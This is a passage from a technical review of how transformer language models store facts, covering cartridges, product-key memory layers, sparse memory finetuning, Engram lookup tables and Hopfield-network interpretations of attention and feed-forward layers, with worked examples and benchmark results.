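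Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared cartridges with LoRA, a common method that adds a small learned correction to a model's weight matrices. At about 0.6 GB, the cartridge scored 4.5 points higher than LoRA on the translation task. The difference was larger on MMLU, a set of exam questions unrelated to the document. MMLU accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA correction grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, but only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the cartridge grew from 0.15 to 0.96 GB. A likely reason is that LoRA alters the computation for every input, while a cartridge has an effect only to the extent that heads attend to it.

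Initialization also affected accuracy. On the medical records, cartridges initialized with random vectors reached 29.9% accuracy, those initialized with the keys and values of random tokens reached 51.3%, and those initialized with the keys and values of the document's first p tokens reached 55.3%. The frozen heads were trained on keys and values that come from tokens, so it's plausible that they can use slots of the same kind more easily.

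A cartridge also needs a sink. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that training was more stable if they left the first key-value pair unchanged, since heads already used it to absorb attention. A single list can thus contain both a sink and stored text. Training takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors for one document and an 8-billion-parameter model, so the method is worthwhile only when many questions concern the same document.

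### Product-key lookup

Comparing every query with every key is affordable for a few thousand slots but not for millions. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, found a way to search a very large memory exactly at little cost. Their layer takes the place of a feed-forward layer and works as follows:

1. A small network turns the input x into a query and splits it into two halves, q₁ and q₂.
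2. The layer has two sets of n half-length keys. It compares q₁ with the first set and q₂ with the second, and keeps the k best matches in each.
3. Each pair made of one half-key from either set belongs to a slot, so there are n² slots. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-scores. The layer adds up the k² pairs of half-keys it kept and selects the k slots with the highest totals.
4. Softmax turns these k scores into weights w_i, and the output is Σ w_i v_i.

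For example, let n = 3 and k = 2, with half-scores of 3, 1 and 0 in the first set and 2, 1.5 and −1 in the second. The layer keeps 3 and 1 from the first set and 2 and 1.5 from the second. The four pairwise sums are 5, 4.5, 3 and 2.5, so it selects the slots that score 5 and 4.5 and gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The layer thus searches nine slots with six half-key comparisons. With n = 1,024, it can search more than a million slots with 2,048 comparisons.

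The search can't miss a slot that belongs in the top k. If a slot's first half-key is not among the k best, then k other slots combine a better first half-key with the same second one, and all of them score higher.

The layer sets every coefficient to zero except those of the slots it selects, so Lample and colleagues compare it to a sparse feed-forward layer with a very large number of hidden units. Its keys are more constrained than those of a feed-forward layer because n² slots share 2n half-keys, but each slot has its own value. The main experiments used four heads that each selected 32 of 262,144 slots. The heads had separate queries and half-keys but shared the values.

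On 28 billion words of news, a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer had a perplexity of 15.6. Without the memory layer, perplexity was 17.7 with 12 layers and 16.0 with 24, and the 24-layer model was about half as fast as the 12-layer model with memory. The memory layer helps because it adds many parameters with little extra computation. When Csordás and colleagues compared product-key memories with feed-forward layers that had the same number of parameters, the feed-forward layers performed better.

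Many slots went unused, so they could not store anything. In a six-layer model with a million slots, only 25.8% of the slots received any weight on the test texts. Normalizing the queries across each batch of training examples raised that share to 80.3% and lowered perplexity from 19.8 to 18.0. The same model without a memory had a perplexity of 23.0.

### Factual questions

Better perplexity could come from grammar or style as easily as from facts. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, therefore tested product-key memories on factual questions. They replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers that share one pool of slots, and multiplied the result y of each lookup by a gate that depends on the input:

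output = W₂(y ⊙ SiLU(W₁x))

They trained models on a trillion tokens, and the table compares the ones built on a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer. NaturalQuestions has questions that people typed into a search engine, TriviaQA has trivia questions, and PIQA has two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Model | Parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.3B | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
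| Mixture of experts | 3.5B | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| PEER | 3.6B | 12.3 | 42.5 | 73.3 |
| Memory, 1 million slots | 3.4B | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory, 64 million slots | 138.7B | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |

With a million slots, the model uses about as much computation as the ordinary transformer, but its score is 76% higher on NaturalQuestions and 31% higher on TriviaQA. On PIQA the gain is about 11%, even counting only the points above the 50% expected from guessing. With 64 million slots, the model comes close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA (64.0), which took ten times as much computation to train.

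The mixture-of-experts model has as many parameters as the memory model but hardly improves on the ordinary transformer, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the result. The comparison may be a little unfair to the mixture-of-experts model, since Berges and colleagues trained it with one rule for assigning tokens to experts and tested it with another.

In a model with 8 billion parameters, 16 million slots raised the TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2 and MMLU from 59.7 to 63.0. Scores rose by 1.8 points on one programming benchmark and fell by 2 on another.

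Replacing three feed-forward layers with memory layers gave better predictions of TriviaQA answers than replacing one, but replacing six was worse than replacing three. The shared memory pool stayed the same size, so the decline at six comes from removing more feed-forward layers. Berges and colleagues infer that memory and feed-forward layers complement each other.

They also tried adding a fixed key-value pair to the selected slots as a sink. They left it out because the gains were small and inconsistent in larger models, and it slowed training somewhat. A sink may be less useful here because the softmax covers only the best matches from a very large memory, and some of those matches are likely to be relevant.

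These scores show that a model with the extra slots stores more facts, but not that it stores them in the slots. The slots could hold other information, freeing up space for facts in the remaining feed-forward layers. Berges and colleagues describe their evidence as "high level".

### Writing new facts into the slots

More direct evidence comes from teaching a model new facts by changing only its slots. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million slots in place of the feed-forward layer in the middle of the network. They wanted to train only the slots that are specific to a new fact. For each batch of training text, they scored slot i by

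[c(i)/Σ_j c(j)] · log[(B + 1)/(B_i + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, B is the number of batches in a sample of general web text, and B_i is the number of those batches that read the slot. Search engines use the same formula, TF-IDF, to find the words that are characteristic of a document.

Lin and colleagues used B = 1,000 background batches. Suppose a slot accounts for 1% of the reads in a batch. If all 1,000 background batches also read it, the logarithm is zero and so is the score. If only nine do, the score is 0.01 × log(1001/10), or about 0.046. They then updated the values of the t highest-scoring slots and froze everything else, including the keys.

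In the main test, the model learned 1,000 TriviaQA facts one after another, each from a batch of 64 paraphrases, with t = 500. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the model on NaturalQuestions, which it had not trained on in this phase.

| What was trained | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| All weights | 89% |
| A LoRA correction | 71% |
| The selected slots | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. It used plain gradient descent, while the others used AdamW, a variant of Adam. The sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW, so the choice of optimizer does not explain why it forgot less. Training all weights with plain gradient descent reached a score of at most 0.65 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method, and by then the fully trained model's NaturalQuestions score had dropped to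 0.01.

A memory layer alone did not prevent forgetting. Training all the weights of the memory model caused severe forgetting, and training every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting than training only the selected slots. Selecting slots by their number of reads, ignoring the background text, was also worse, especially when t was only 50. Lin and colleagues suggest that some slots serve general functions, such as predicting syntax, and that changing them harms unrelated abilities.

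Even in a memory built for sparse access, a fact is spread over many slots. Lin and colleagues counted the slots that the question and all the paraphrases of a fact read in common, and typically found 100 to 500. The name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*, Vienna, had 169 such slots, and training 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly. The first US-born winner of golf's British Open, Walter Hagen, had 193, and training 100 was enough. The slots that the method selected were often read at the boundaries of names. These counts describe how the model takes in new facts during finetuning, and what it learned in its original training may be laid out differently.

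The method also worked for whole documents. On 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with t = 10,000, it learned as much as the alternatives and forgot much less. Two follow-ups, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) and *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), add memory layers to models that were trained without them.

### Looking up phrases instead of matching keys

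In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, published in January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University tested Engram, a memory without learned keys. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and fixed hash functions convert each of these short phrases into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors. Different phrases can land on the same row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each phrase length and joins the retrieved vectors into one vector e.

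The context then determines how much of e to use. With h for the residual stream vector, Engram computes

α = σ(RMSNorm(h)·RMSNorm(W_K e)/√d)

and passes on α·W_V e, followed by a short convolution that mixes nearby positions. This resembles attention with a single slot and a sigmoid instead of a softmax. If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, α can approach zero, so there is no need for a sink.

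Cheng and colleagues compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. One is a mixture of experts whose router can choose from 72 experts. The other replaces 17 of those experts with 5.7 billion parameters of Engram memory. Both trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
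| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Engram improves plain recall less than reasoning, in contrast to the results with product keys. Cheng and colleagues think Engram reduces the processing needed in the early layers. They cite an earlier study of how a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the first layers represent a country, then a royal title, and only the sixth layer represents Diana. Engram's table can supply information about the whole name at once. Consistent with this explanation, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without Engram.

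The experts that the tables replaced could also store facts, so the TriviaQA score rises only if the tables store them better than those experts did. The tables could therefore contain many facts even though the gain is small.

The best layer for the memory also differs. A single Engram module worked best in layer 2 of a 12-layer model, while product-key memory in a six-layer model worked best in layer 5 and worst in layer 1. A learned key has to match what the earlier layers have worked out, whereas the phrase that Engram looks up is known from the start. But the context has less influence over what Engram retrieves. It looks up the same rows for "Blade Runner" whether the question is about the director or the year of release, and later layers have to pick out the answer.

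Li, Sigal and Liao (2026), in *MoME*, object that such tables give "python" the same vector whether it refers to the snake or the programming language. Their design gives each token several slots and uses the residual stream to choose among them. In a model with 135 million parameters outside the memory, an ordinary table with one entry per token lowered the error on held-out text from 0.8785 to 0.8633 bits per byte. A memory of the same size with slots chosen by context lowered it to 0.8621, or to 0.8611 if similar tokens shared slots. Most of the benefit in this test came from having a table at all, though Li and colleagues did find that the model used different slots for different senses of words such as "python" and "bank".

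### Why some slots absorb attention and others store facts

Each slot can supply only one vector, so the number of slots limits how many different vectors the layer can supply. With the same selection rule, increasing the number of slots from one million to 64 million raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's TriviaQA score from 42.9 to 62.1.

The selection rule affects what a slot can learn. A sink receives weight at nearly every position of every text, so training pulls its value toward a constant that suits all of them. In a product-key memory, a value changes only when an input selects its slot, so a slot that responds mainly to a rare name can keep what it has learned while the model trains on millions of other sentences.

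Cartridges show that the training signal separately affects what slots learn. They use the same kind of parameters as the learned attention biases in GPT-2, but they are trained on a single document, so they learn its contents. Next-token prediction and the conversation method both stored the document in the slots, but only with the conversation method could the model use the slots to answer varied questions.

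By these criteria, an ordinary feed-forward layer lies between a sink and a large memory. The layer that Lin and colleagues replaced had 8,192 hidden units, far more than a few persistent vectors but less than a hundredth of the number of slots in the memory that replaced it. An ordinary layer computes every unit for every token, without limiting how many can contribute. Many different inputs can therefore change the same value during training, and sparse selection reduces this interference. The results from memory layers don't show that ordinary layers keep facts apart in the same way, and the harm from replacing six ordinary layers suggests that they also do something else.

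The key-value form also cannot explain the success of memory layers, because the ordinary transformer in the comparison has it too. Each slot in PEER has an input vector and an output vector, like a hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, and product keys choose which slots to use. PEER scored 42.5 on TriviaQA, almost the same as the memory model with a million slots, while the ordinary transformer scored 32.6. Unlike the ordinary transformer, PEER and the memory model both have a very large number of slots and a rule that picks a few of them for each token.

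## What does the Hopfield network reading add?

The Hopfield network reading might help explain how well a feed-forward layer recalls what it stores, which calling the layer's weights keys and values does not. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and can restore a damaged copy of one of them. The theory of these networks includes proofs about when recall succeeds. Later versions have update rules that look much like attention and feed-forward layers, so the theory might apply to those layers too.

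### Settling on a stored pattern

A classical Hopfield network has N neurons, each with the value 1 or −1. The list of their values is the network's state x, and the stored patterns k_i are lists of the same kind. Every state has an energy,

E(x) = −½ Σ_i (k_i·x)²

which is low when the state closely resembles a stored pattern. The network flips one neuron at a time if the flip lowers the energy, and it stops when no flip does.

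Suppose six neurons store the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1), and the network starts from the first pattern with the last entry wrong. The dot products with the two patterns are 4 and 2, so the energy is −½(16 + 4) = −10. Flipping the last entry to its correct value changes the dot products to 6 and 0 and lowers the energy to −18. No other single flip from the starting state lowers the energy. Any flip from the corrected state would raise it, so the network stays there, having recalled the stored pattern from a copy with one wrong entry.

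With too many patterns this goes wrong, because several of them contribute similar amounts to the energy and the network settles on a state that matches none. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a steeper function F:

E(x) = −Σ_i F(k_i·x)

When F(z) = zⁿ, setting n = 2 gives the classical network, apart from a constant factor. In the example's starting state, the first pattern contributes 4 times as much as the second when n = 2 and 16 times as much when n = 4. Because a steeper F distinguishes similar patterns better, the network can store many more patterns than it has neurons. These networks are called dense associative memories or modern Hopfield networks.

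Krotov and Hopfield also tried functions that are zero for negative z. Their simplest example is exclusive-or. With 1 for true and −1 for false, the network stores the four rows of the truth table, (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), where the third entry is the answer. Given two inputs, it holds the first two neurons fixed and sets the third to the value that gives the lower energy. For the inputs 1 and 1, the right completion (1, 1, −1) has a dot product of 3 with one pattern and −1 with the other three. The wrong completion (1, 1, 1) has a dot product of −3 with one pattern and 1 with the other three. The squares add up to 12 for both completions, so the classical network can't distinguish them. If negative dot products count as zero, the sums are 9 for the right completion and 3 for the wrong one, and the network gives the right answer.

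### One update as a feed-forward layer

In the exclusive-or memory, one part of each pattern is the question and the other part is the answer. Krotov and Hopfield showed that a single update of such a memory is the same computation as a network with one hidden layer. Write k_i for the question part of pattern i and v_i for the answer part, and split the state into x and y in the same way. The energy is then

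E(x, y) = −Σ_i F(k_i·x + v_i·y)

Keep x fixed, start y at zero and move it in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. By the chain rule, that direction is

Σ_i F′(k_i·x) v_i

which is a feed-forward layer whose activation function is the derivative of F. For ReLU, F(z) is ½z² for positive z and zero otherwise. In the exclusive-or example, the layer has four slots, one of which has the key (1, 1) and the value −1. For the input (1, 1) only that slot is active, with a coefficient of 2, and the sign of the output, −2, is the right answer.

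This duality places no condition on the keys and values, and nearly any activation function is the derivative of some function. So the duality holds even for a layer with random weights, as does the sum over slots. The duality is more informative about the choice of activation function. Krotov and Hopfield trained memories with 2,000 patterns to classify handwritten digits, using different powers n. At n = 2 or 3, the learned patterns looked like strokes and fragments, and most of them voted for three to five different digits. At n = 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of them, and over 40% voted for only one digit. At this power, for more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, every other pattern contributed less than 90% as much as the strongest one.

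ReLU corresponds to n = 2. Krotov and Hopfield group activation functions by their behavior for large inputs, which puts GELU in the same group as ReLU. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) also classes a ReLU version as a classical Hopfield network and reserves "dense" for activations with a sharp peak around each pattern. By this analogy, an ordinary feed-forward layer should use many slots together, each holding a feature, and storing one whole item per slot would require a steeper activation function. Digit images differ greatly from text, so this is only a reason to expect language models to share slots in this way.

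In a transformer, x and y are not separate, because the layer adds its output to the residual stream it reads from. Treating the layer as a memory that settles therefore requires tracking how x changes.

### Attention as recall

For attention, Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, found an energy that gives this movement. They let the states and patterns have any real entries and used

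E(x) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β k_i·x) + ½‖x‖² + constant

A gradient step of size 1 replaces x with

Σ_i softmax(β k_1·x, …, β k_K·x)_i k_i

With β = 1/√d_h, the Hopfield update is softmax attention in which every value equals its key. To get values that differ from the keys, Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the result by another matrix, which makes each value a fixed linear function of its key.

One update is sometimes enough to recall a pattern. Suppose the patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the starting state is (2, 1). With β = 1, the first update gives (0.71, 0.27), but further updates lead to (0, 0.44), a blend of all three patterns. With β = 8, the first update gives (1.00, 0.00) to two decimals, and the state stays there. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the result depends on how well a pattern is separated from the others, meaning how far its dot product with itself exceeds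 its dot product with any other pattern. If the separation is large compared with 1/β, one update from a nearby state lands very close to the pattern. If no pattern is well separated, the state ends up near the average of them all, and a cluster of similar patterns can have its own resting point.

They sorted the attention heads of BERT, Google's language model, into these categories by counting how many tokens it takes to collect 90% of a head's attention. In the lower layers, many heads spread that 90% over more than half of the tokens, so they were averaging rather than retrieving.

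Ramsauer and colleagues also built a layer whose stored patterns are fixed or learned and do not come from the current input, and they suggest it as a substitute for a fully connected layer. If each pattern joins an example to its label, one matrix can select the example as the key and another can select the label as the value. With training molecules as the stored patterns, such a layer matched or beat the best known results on two of four drug-design datasets. With learned patterns, the layer is a softmax memory much like the one Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried in 2019. The poor results of softmax over learned slots in later language models are therefore evidence against using this version as a general replacement for feed-forward layers.

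### Why separate values break the energy

For an element-wise activation φ = F′, a gradient step of size η on E(x) = −Σ_i F(k_i·x) gives

x + η Σ_i φ(k_i·x) k_i

This is a residual feed-forward layer in which each value is η times its key. If each slot has its own weight c_i in the energy, its value becomes ηc_i k_i. A negative c_i pushes the state away from that slot's pattern.

Real layers learn their values separately. To find out whether such a layer could still be a gradient step on some other energy, one can look at the matrix of its partial derivatives,

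J(x) = Σ_i φ′(k_i·x) v_i k_iᵀ

A gradient always has a symmetric matrix of derivatives, because the order in which one differentiates an energy twice doesn't matter. The three-slot ReLU layer used earlier had the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At x = (2, 1), the first two slots are active and J is the identity matrix, which is symmetric. At x = (−2, 1), the last two are active and

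J = [[−1, 0], [−1, 1]]

If a small change in the first entry of a feed-forward layer's input x changes the second entry of its output, but a small change in the second entry of x does not change the first entry of the output, then the layer is not the gradient of any energy.

When x crosses the boundary at which slot i of a ReLU layer switches on, J changes by v_i k_iᵀ. If J is symmetric on both sides, this change must be symmetric too, which requires v_i to be a multiple of k_i. So unless several slots share a boundary, a ReLU layer is a gradient step on an energy only if every value is a multiple of its own key.

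Without an energy, repeated updates may never settle. Consider four slots with the keys (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and the values (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). For x = (a, b) the output is (−b, a), at a right angle to x. If the state moved in very small steps in the direction of the output, it would circle forever, so no energy could fall at every step. *Hierarchical Associative Memory* (Krotov, 2021) makes the same point about networks with many layers, where an energy exists only if the feedback weights are the transpose of the forward weights.

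The condition can be relaxed a little: small steps still lower E, though not along the steepest path, if one symmetric matrix P with positive eigenvalues maps every key to its value, so that v_i = P k_i. *NRGPT* (2025) uses a similar rule in a GPT-style model, where the outgoing weights of the feed-forward layer are the incoming weights times one shared matrix. That matrix has d² entries, while the values of an ordinary layer with m = 4d have 4d², so the values are still much more constrained than in an ordinary layer.

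A Hopfield network uses the same patterns at every step, so later steps can correct errors from the first. An ordinary transformer applies each feed-forward layer once, and the next block has different keys and values, so reducing one layer's energy guarantees nothing about the next layer's. *NRGPT* avoids this problem by reusing its weights. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) compares one of its iterations to a transformer layer in which attention and the feed-forward layer work in parallel, with the same weights each time.

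The other difference concerns what the memory returns. A layer whose values equal its keys responds to "Blade Runner" by adding more of "Blade Runner", whereas answering a question about the film's director means adding "Ridley Scott". Storing a pattern k = a + b, where a stands for the film and b for the director, gets around this. If a and b are perpendicular, the cue a activates the slot, which then adds both a and b. But the cue b also activates the slot, so it recalls the film from the director too. A slot with the key a and the value b works in one direction only and doesn't strengthen its own cue. The energy of the residual stream doesn't permit such a slot, but the duality of Krotov and Hopfield does, because it keeps the question and the answer in separate parts of the state.

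### How parallel are keys and values in trained models?

An energy requires parallel keys and values, so the cosine between each key and its value is useful to measure. It is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and typically within a few hundredths of zero for random vectors with thousands of entries.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the cosine between the key and value of every hidden unit in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M. The cosines ranged from about −0.8 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, 36% of the value's squared length lies outside the direction of the key, so hardly any unit meets the strict condition. Almost all the most frequently active units had values nearly opposite to their keys, and most of these units were in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues could not explain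 this, and in October 2026 *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* still described it as unexplained. These units remove part of what they detect, whereas a memory that completes patterns would add to it.

Gated layers have two incoming vectors per unit, k_i inside the SiLU and u_i outside it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared both with the value v_i in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all units, and as many as half in layers 7 to 11, had a value whose cosine with k_i or u_i was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Chance would produce far fewer. In more than 80% of the units with such a cosine, the value points roughly the same way as u_i but is nearly perpendicular to k_i.

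Units of this type are close to a classical Hopfield memory with adjustable strength. If we treat the gate's output a_i = SiLU(k_i·x) as a constant, a unit with v_i = u_i takes a gradient step on −½a_i(u_i·x)², the quadratic energy of the 1982 network. Gerstner and Schütze give an example from the model OLMo-7B, where a unit detects that the next word may be "well", as after "Oh", and strengthens that prediction.

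The resemblance depends on depth. In all 12 models, the median cosine between u_i and v_i is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end, where units tend to reduce what they detect. A positive cosine also doesn't prove pattern completion. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a unit could detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin", which is related but different, and its weights would look much the same as those of a unit that strengthens its input. They found that values are almost never parallel to the incoming vectors and infer that units add new but related information. They haven't yet switched units off to see what happens, and they chose their case studies from units in the last layers that looked easy to interpret.

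### Models that force keys and values to match

Another approach is to design a model around an energy function and test how well it works. In *Energy Transformer*, Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) designed a transformer block in which attention and a feed-forward layer with tied weights both lower the same total energy. The model applies this one block repeatedly to the same tokens. The feed-forward layer's energy is −Σ_i F(k_i·g), where g is the token's vector after layer normalization, and its update to the token is Σ_i F′(k_i·g) k_i. Hoover and colleagues prove that the total energy never rises in the continuous-time version of the model, even though the update changes the unnormalized vector and the energy depends on the normalized one.

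The model was trained to fill in photographs in which half of the 16-by-16-pixel patches were missing. In the first steps, nearly all useful information for a missing patch came from attention, which brought in structure from the visible patches. Later the feed-forward part took over and sharpened the result. The theory predicts this for a memory that stores typical image patches and corrects a rough guess. The model still did poorly on larger structures and failed, for example, to fill in both eyes of a white dog.

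Hoover and colleagues reported numerical comparisons for graphs but not for photographs. The Energy Transformer beat a standard graph transformer at detecting abnormal accounts, reviews and users in all eight comparisons of F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. On one set of financial accounts, the Energy Transformer scored 88.2 and the standard transformer 83.6. The models also differ in their attention and in whether they reuse weights, so the tied keys and values may not explain the higher scores. Hoover and colleagues left language to future work.

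Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, tested language models. They derive a gated layer from an energy that depends on the vector h that enters the layer:

E(x | h) = −Σ_i (u_i·h) F(k_i·x),  F′ = SiLU

The vector x starts at h, and one gradient step adds Σ_i (u_i·h) SiLU(k_i·h) k_i. This is a SwiGLU layer in which each value equals k_i, the key inside the SiLU. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the values line up clearly with either k_i or u_i, and most of those line up with u_i, the vector outside the SiLU. Training therefore doesn't seem to move ordinary layers toward this design.

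If the energy can depend on h, any feed-forward layer can be described as a single step downhill, because the energy −FFN(h)·x has FFN(h) as its downhill direction in x. This includes ordinary layers with separate keys and values. The energy restricts the layer only if one chooses a specific form for it, as Xu and colleagues do, or takes several steps with h fixed.

The experiments used Llama-style models with 86 to 162 million parameters. Tying the values to the keys removed a third of the feed-forward parameters and raised perplexity. Widening the layer to restore the parameter count gave a modest improvement but required extra computation. A second gradient step in each layer narrowed the gap to the ordinary model without closing it, and three or more steps gave no consistent further gain. Applying an ordinary feed-forward layer twice helped little or not at all, which suggests that the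 second step works better when the layer is designed for it.

The tied layer did better on a small artificial task, fitting smooth random functions. With one step, its test error was 0.0119, compared with 0.0122 for a gated layer with 50% more parameters. Two steps lowered the error to 0.0092, and eight steps to 0.0088.

Xu and colleagues also trained language models with both tied attention and tied feed-forward layers, using two steps in each. These models had fewer parameters than the Llama baselines and about the same perplexity. Tying attention probably accounts for most of this result, since tied attention alone could beat the baseline with two steps and the tied feed-forward layer alone could not. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues relate tied attention to modern Hopfield networks, but they write that for the feed-forward energy "the link to memory association here is unclear", as are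 its convergence guarantees and capacity limits. The experiments are therefore better evidence that tying weights saves parameters than that feed-forward layers recall patterns.

Hopfield theory has also led to a change to transformers that does not keep the energy function. A modern Hopfield network has a second set of neurons, the hidden state, which holds the scores of the stored patterns. Ordinary attention corresponds to the limit in which these neurons adjust instantly. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, let them adjust gradually, so that each layer applies softmax to an even mix of its own scores and those carried over from earlier layers. They also changed the balance between the attention output and the residual stream. The perplexity of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text fell from 22.87 to 20.70. A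 Llama-style model improved less, from 14.49 to 14.29.

Masumura and Taki note that their keys and values are separate, which violates the assumption behind the falling energy. The convergence theorems therefore don't explain the gain. The idea also doesn't carry over easily to feed-forward layers. Averaging attention scores across layers makes sense because a score refers to the same token in every layer, but hidden unit 5 in one feed-forward layer has no connection with hidden unit 5 in the next.

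### Recall in a single step

An ordinary feed-forward layer performs only one update step, so the Hopfield theory is useful for it only if one step is enough to retrieve a stored pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one step can be enough with softmax, because the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the best match. Krotov and Hopfield argue that one step is also enough when n, the power in the energy function, is large and a single pattern dominates. Neither reason applies to a layer that uses ReLU.

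If the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the values equal the keys, and the input is (0.8, 0.6), then the ReLU coefficients are 0.8 and 0.6, and the output is the same mixture as the input. More steps would not turn it into a stored pattern, because the mixture's energy is −½(0.64 + 0.36) = −0.5, the same as a stored pattern's. The classical network avoids this problem because its neurons can only be 1 or −1, which rules out most mixtures, whereas entries of the residual stream can be any number. With n = 3 and F(z) = z³/3 for positive z, the stored patterns have an energy of −0.33 and the mixture only −0.24, so the network would move toward the nearer pattern.

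A feed-forward layer can get a similar effect from its biases. With a bias of −0.6 on both slots, the coefficients become 0.2 and 0, so only the better match contributes. Layer normalization keeps the input's length steady enough for this fixed threshold to work, but many current language models have no biases.

Gating provides another way. Gerstner and Schütze found that k_i and u_i are usually close to perpendicular but often test for the same concept, which they call double checking. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). For an input t·(1, 1) with large t, a unit with these two incoming vectors has a coefficient of SiLU(t)·t, or about t², so along that direction it responds like a dense associative memory with n = 3. The coefficient is positive only when both entries of the input have the same sign, and it stays small when both are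 negative. A gated layer can therefore be more selective than a ReLU layer without biases, although no theorem about Hopfield networks covers gated layers.

The capacity theorems don't transfer directly to feed-forward layers. Krotov and Hopfield count how many random patterns can remain unchanged under the network's update, with each pattern serving as both cue and answer. A feed-forward layer has to produce a value separate from the key in one pass. Their method of calculation still applies, since recall in both cases works as long as the right slot contributes more than the combined noise from all the others.

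## How many associations can a fixed set of slots hold?

A query that matches one key well usually matches other keys a little, so the layer also adds a portion of their values to the output. Suppose two slots have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The query (1, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0.6, so a ReLU layer outputs v₁ + 0.6v₂ instead of v₁. Perpendicular keys would avoid this interference, but a space of d dimensions has only d perpendicular directions, and a feed-forward layer usually has 4d slots.

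### Noise from the other slots

Zhong and colleagues calculated how much interference to expect in a memory with N slots. They assume that each slot holds one association, that all entries of the keys and values are independent standard normal numbers, and that the query is exactly equal to one stored key, k_i. If s is the function that turns a score into a coefficient, the output is

s(k_i·k_i) v_i + Σ_{j≠i} s(k_j·k_i) v_j

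The first term is the signal and the sum is the noise. The average squared length of the noise, divided by the squared length of the signal, is about

N · E[s(k_j·k_i)²] / s(k_i·k_i)²

The right key's score is about d, while the other scores have a mean of about zero and a variance of about d. With linear coefficients, s(z) = z, the ratio is therefore N·d/d² = N/d. ReLU removes the half of the noise that comes from negative scores. For s(z) = exp(z/τ), the average in the numerator is exp(2d/τ²) and the denominator is exp(2d/τ). The table uses N = 1,024, d = 64 and τ = √d = 8, the usual scaling in attention.

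| Coefficients | Noise-to-signal ratio | Value | Length of noise relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | N/d | 16 | 4 |
| ReLU | N/(2d) | 8 | 2.8 |
| Exponential | N/exp(2(τ−1)d/τ²) | 0.0009 | 0.03 |

The softmax denominator makes no difference here, because it divides the signal and the noise by the same number.

Under these assumptions, feed-forward layers and attention differ greatly in how cleanly they return a single item, even if they are the same kind of memory. Both are sums over slots, but the choice of coefficient changes the ratio by a factor of more than 9,000. A ReLU layer with 4d slots has a ratio of 2 at any width, while an attention head with keys of length 128 could choose among 100,000 tokens with a ratio of about 0.0001.

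Much of ReLU's disadvantage, however, comes from the missing biases. Suppose every slot has a bias of −32, half the score of the right key. A random key's score has a standard deviation of 8, so it must be four standard deviations above average to activate its slot. The same approximation then gives a ratio of 0.0002, lower than the exponential's. This works only if good matches have predictable scores, and many current models have no biases. Gating helps less. A gated unit whose two incoming vectors are equal responds roughly like z² to positive scores, which gives a ratio of about 0.4.

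### Does imprecise matching suit feed-forward layers?

Zhong and colleagues hypothesize that imprecise matching suits feed-forward layers because it lets many facts share the same slots, and these ratios quantify the imprecision. SoLU's ratio is about 5N/(d·exp(2√d)), far below ReLU's, and models with SoLU did worse on TriviaQA. This result is consistent with the hypothesis, but one benchmark is weak evidence.

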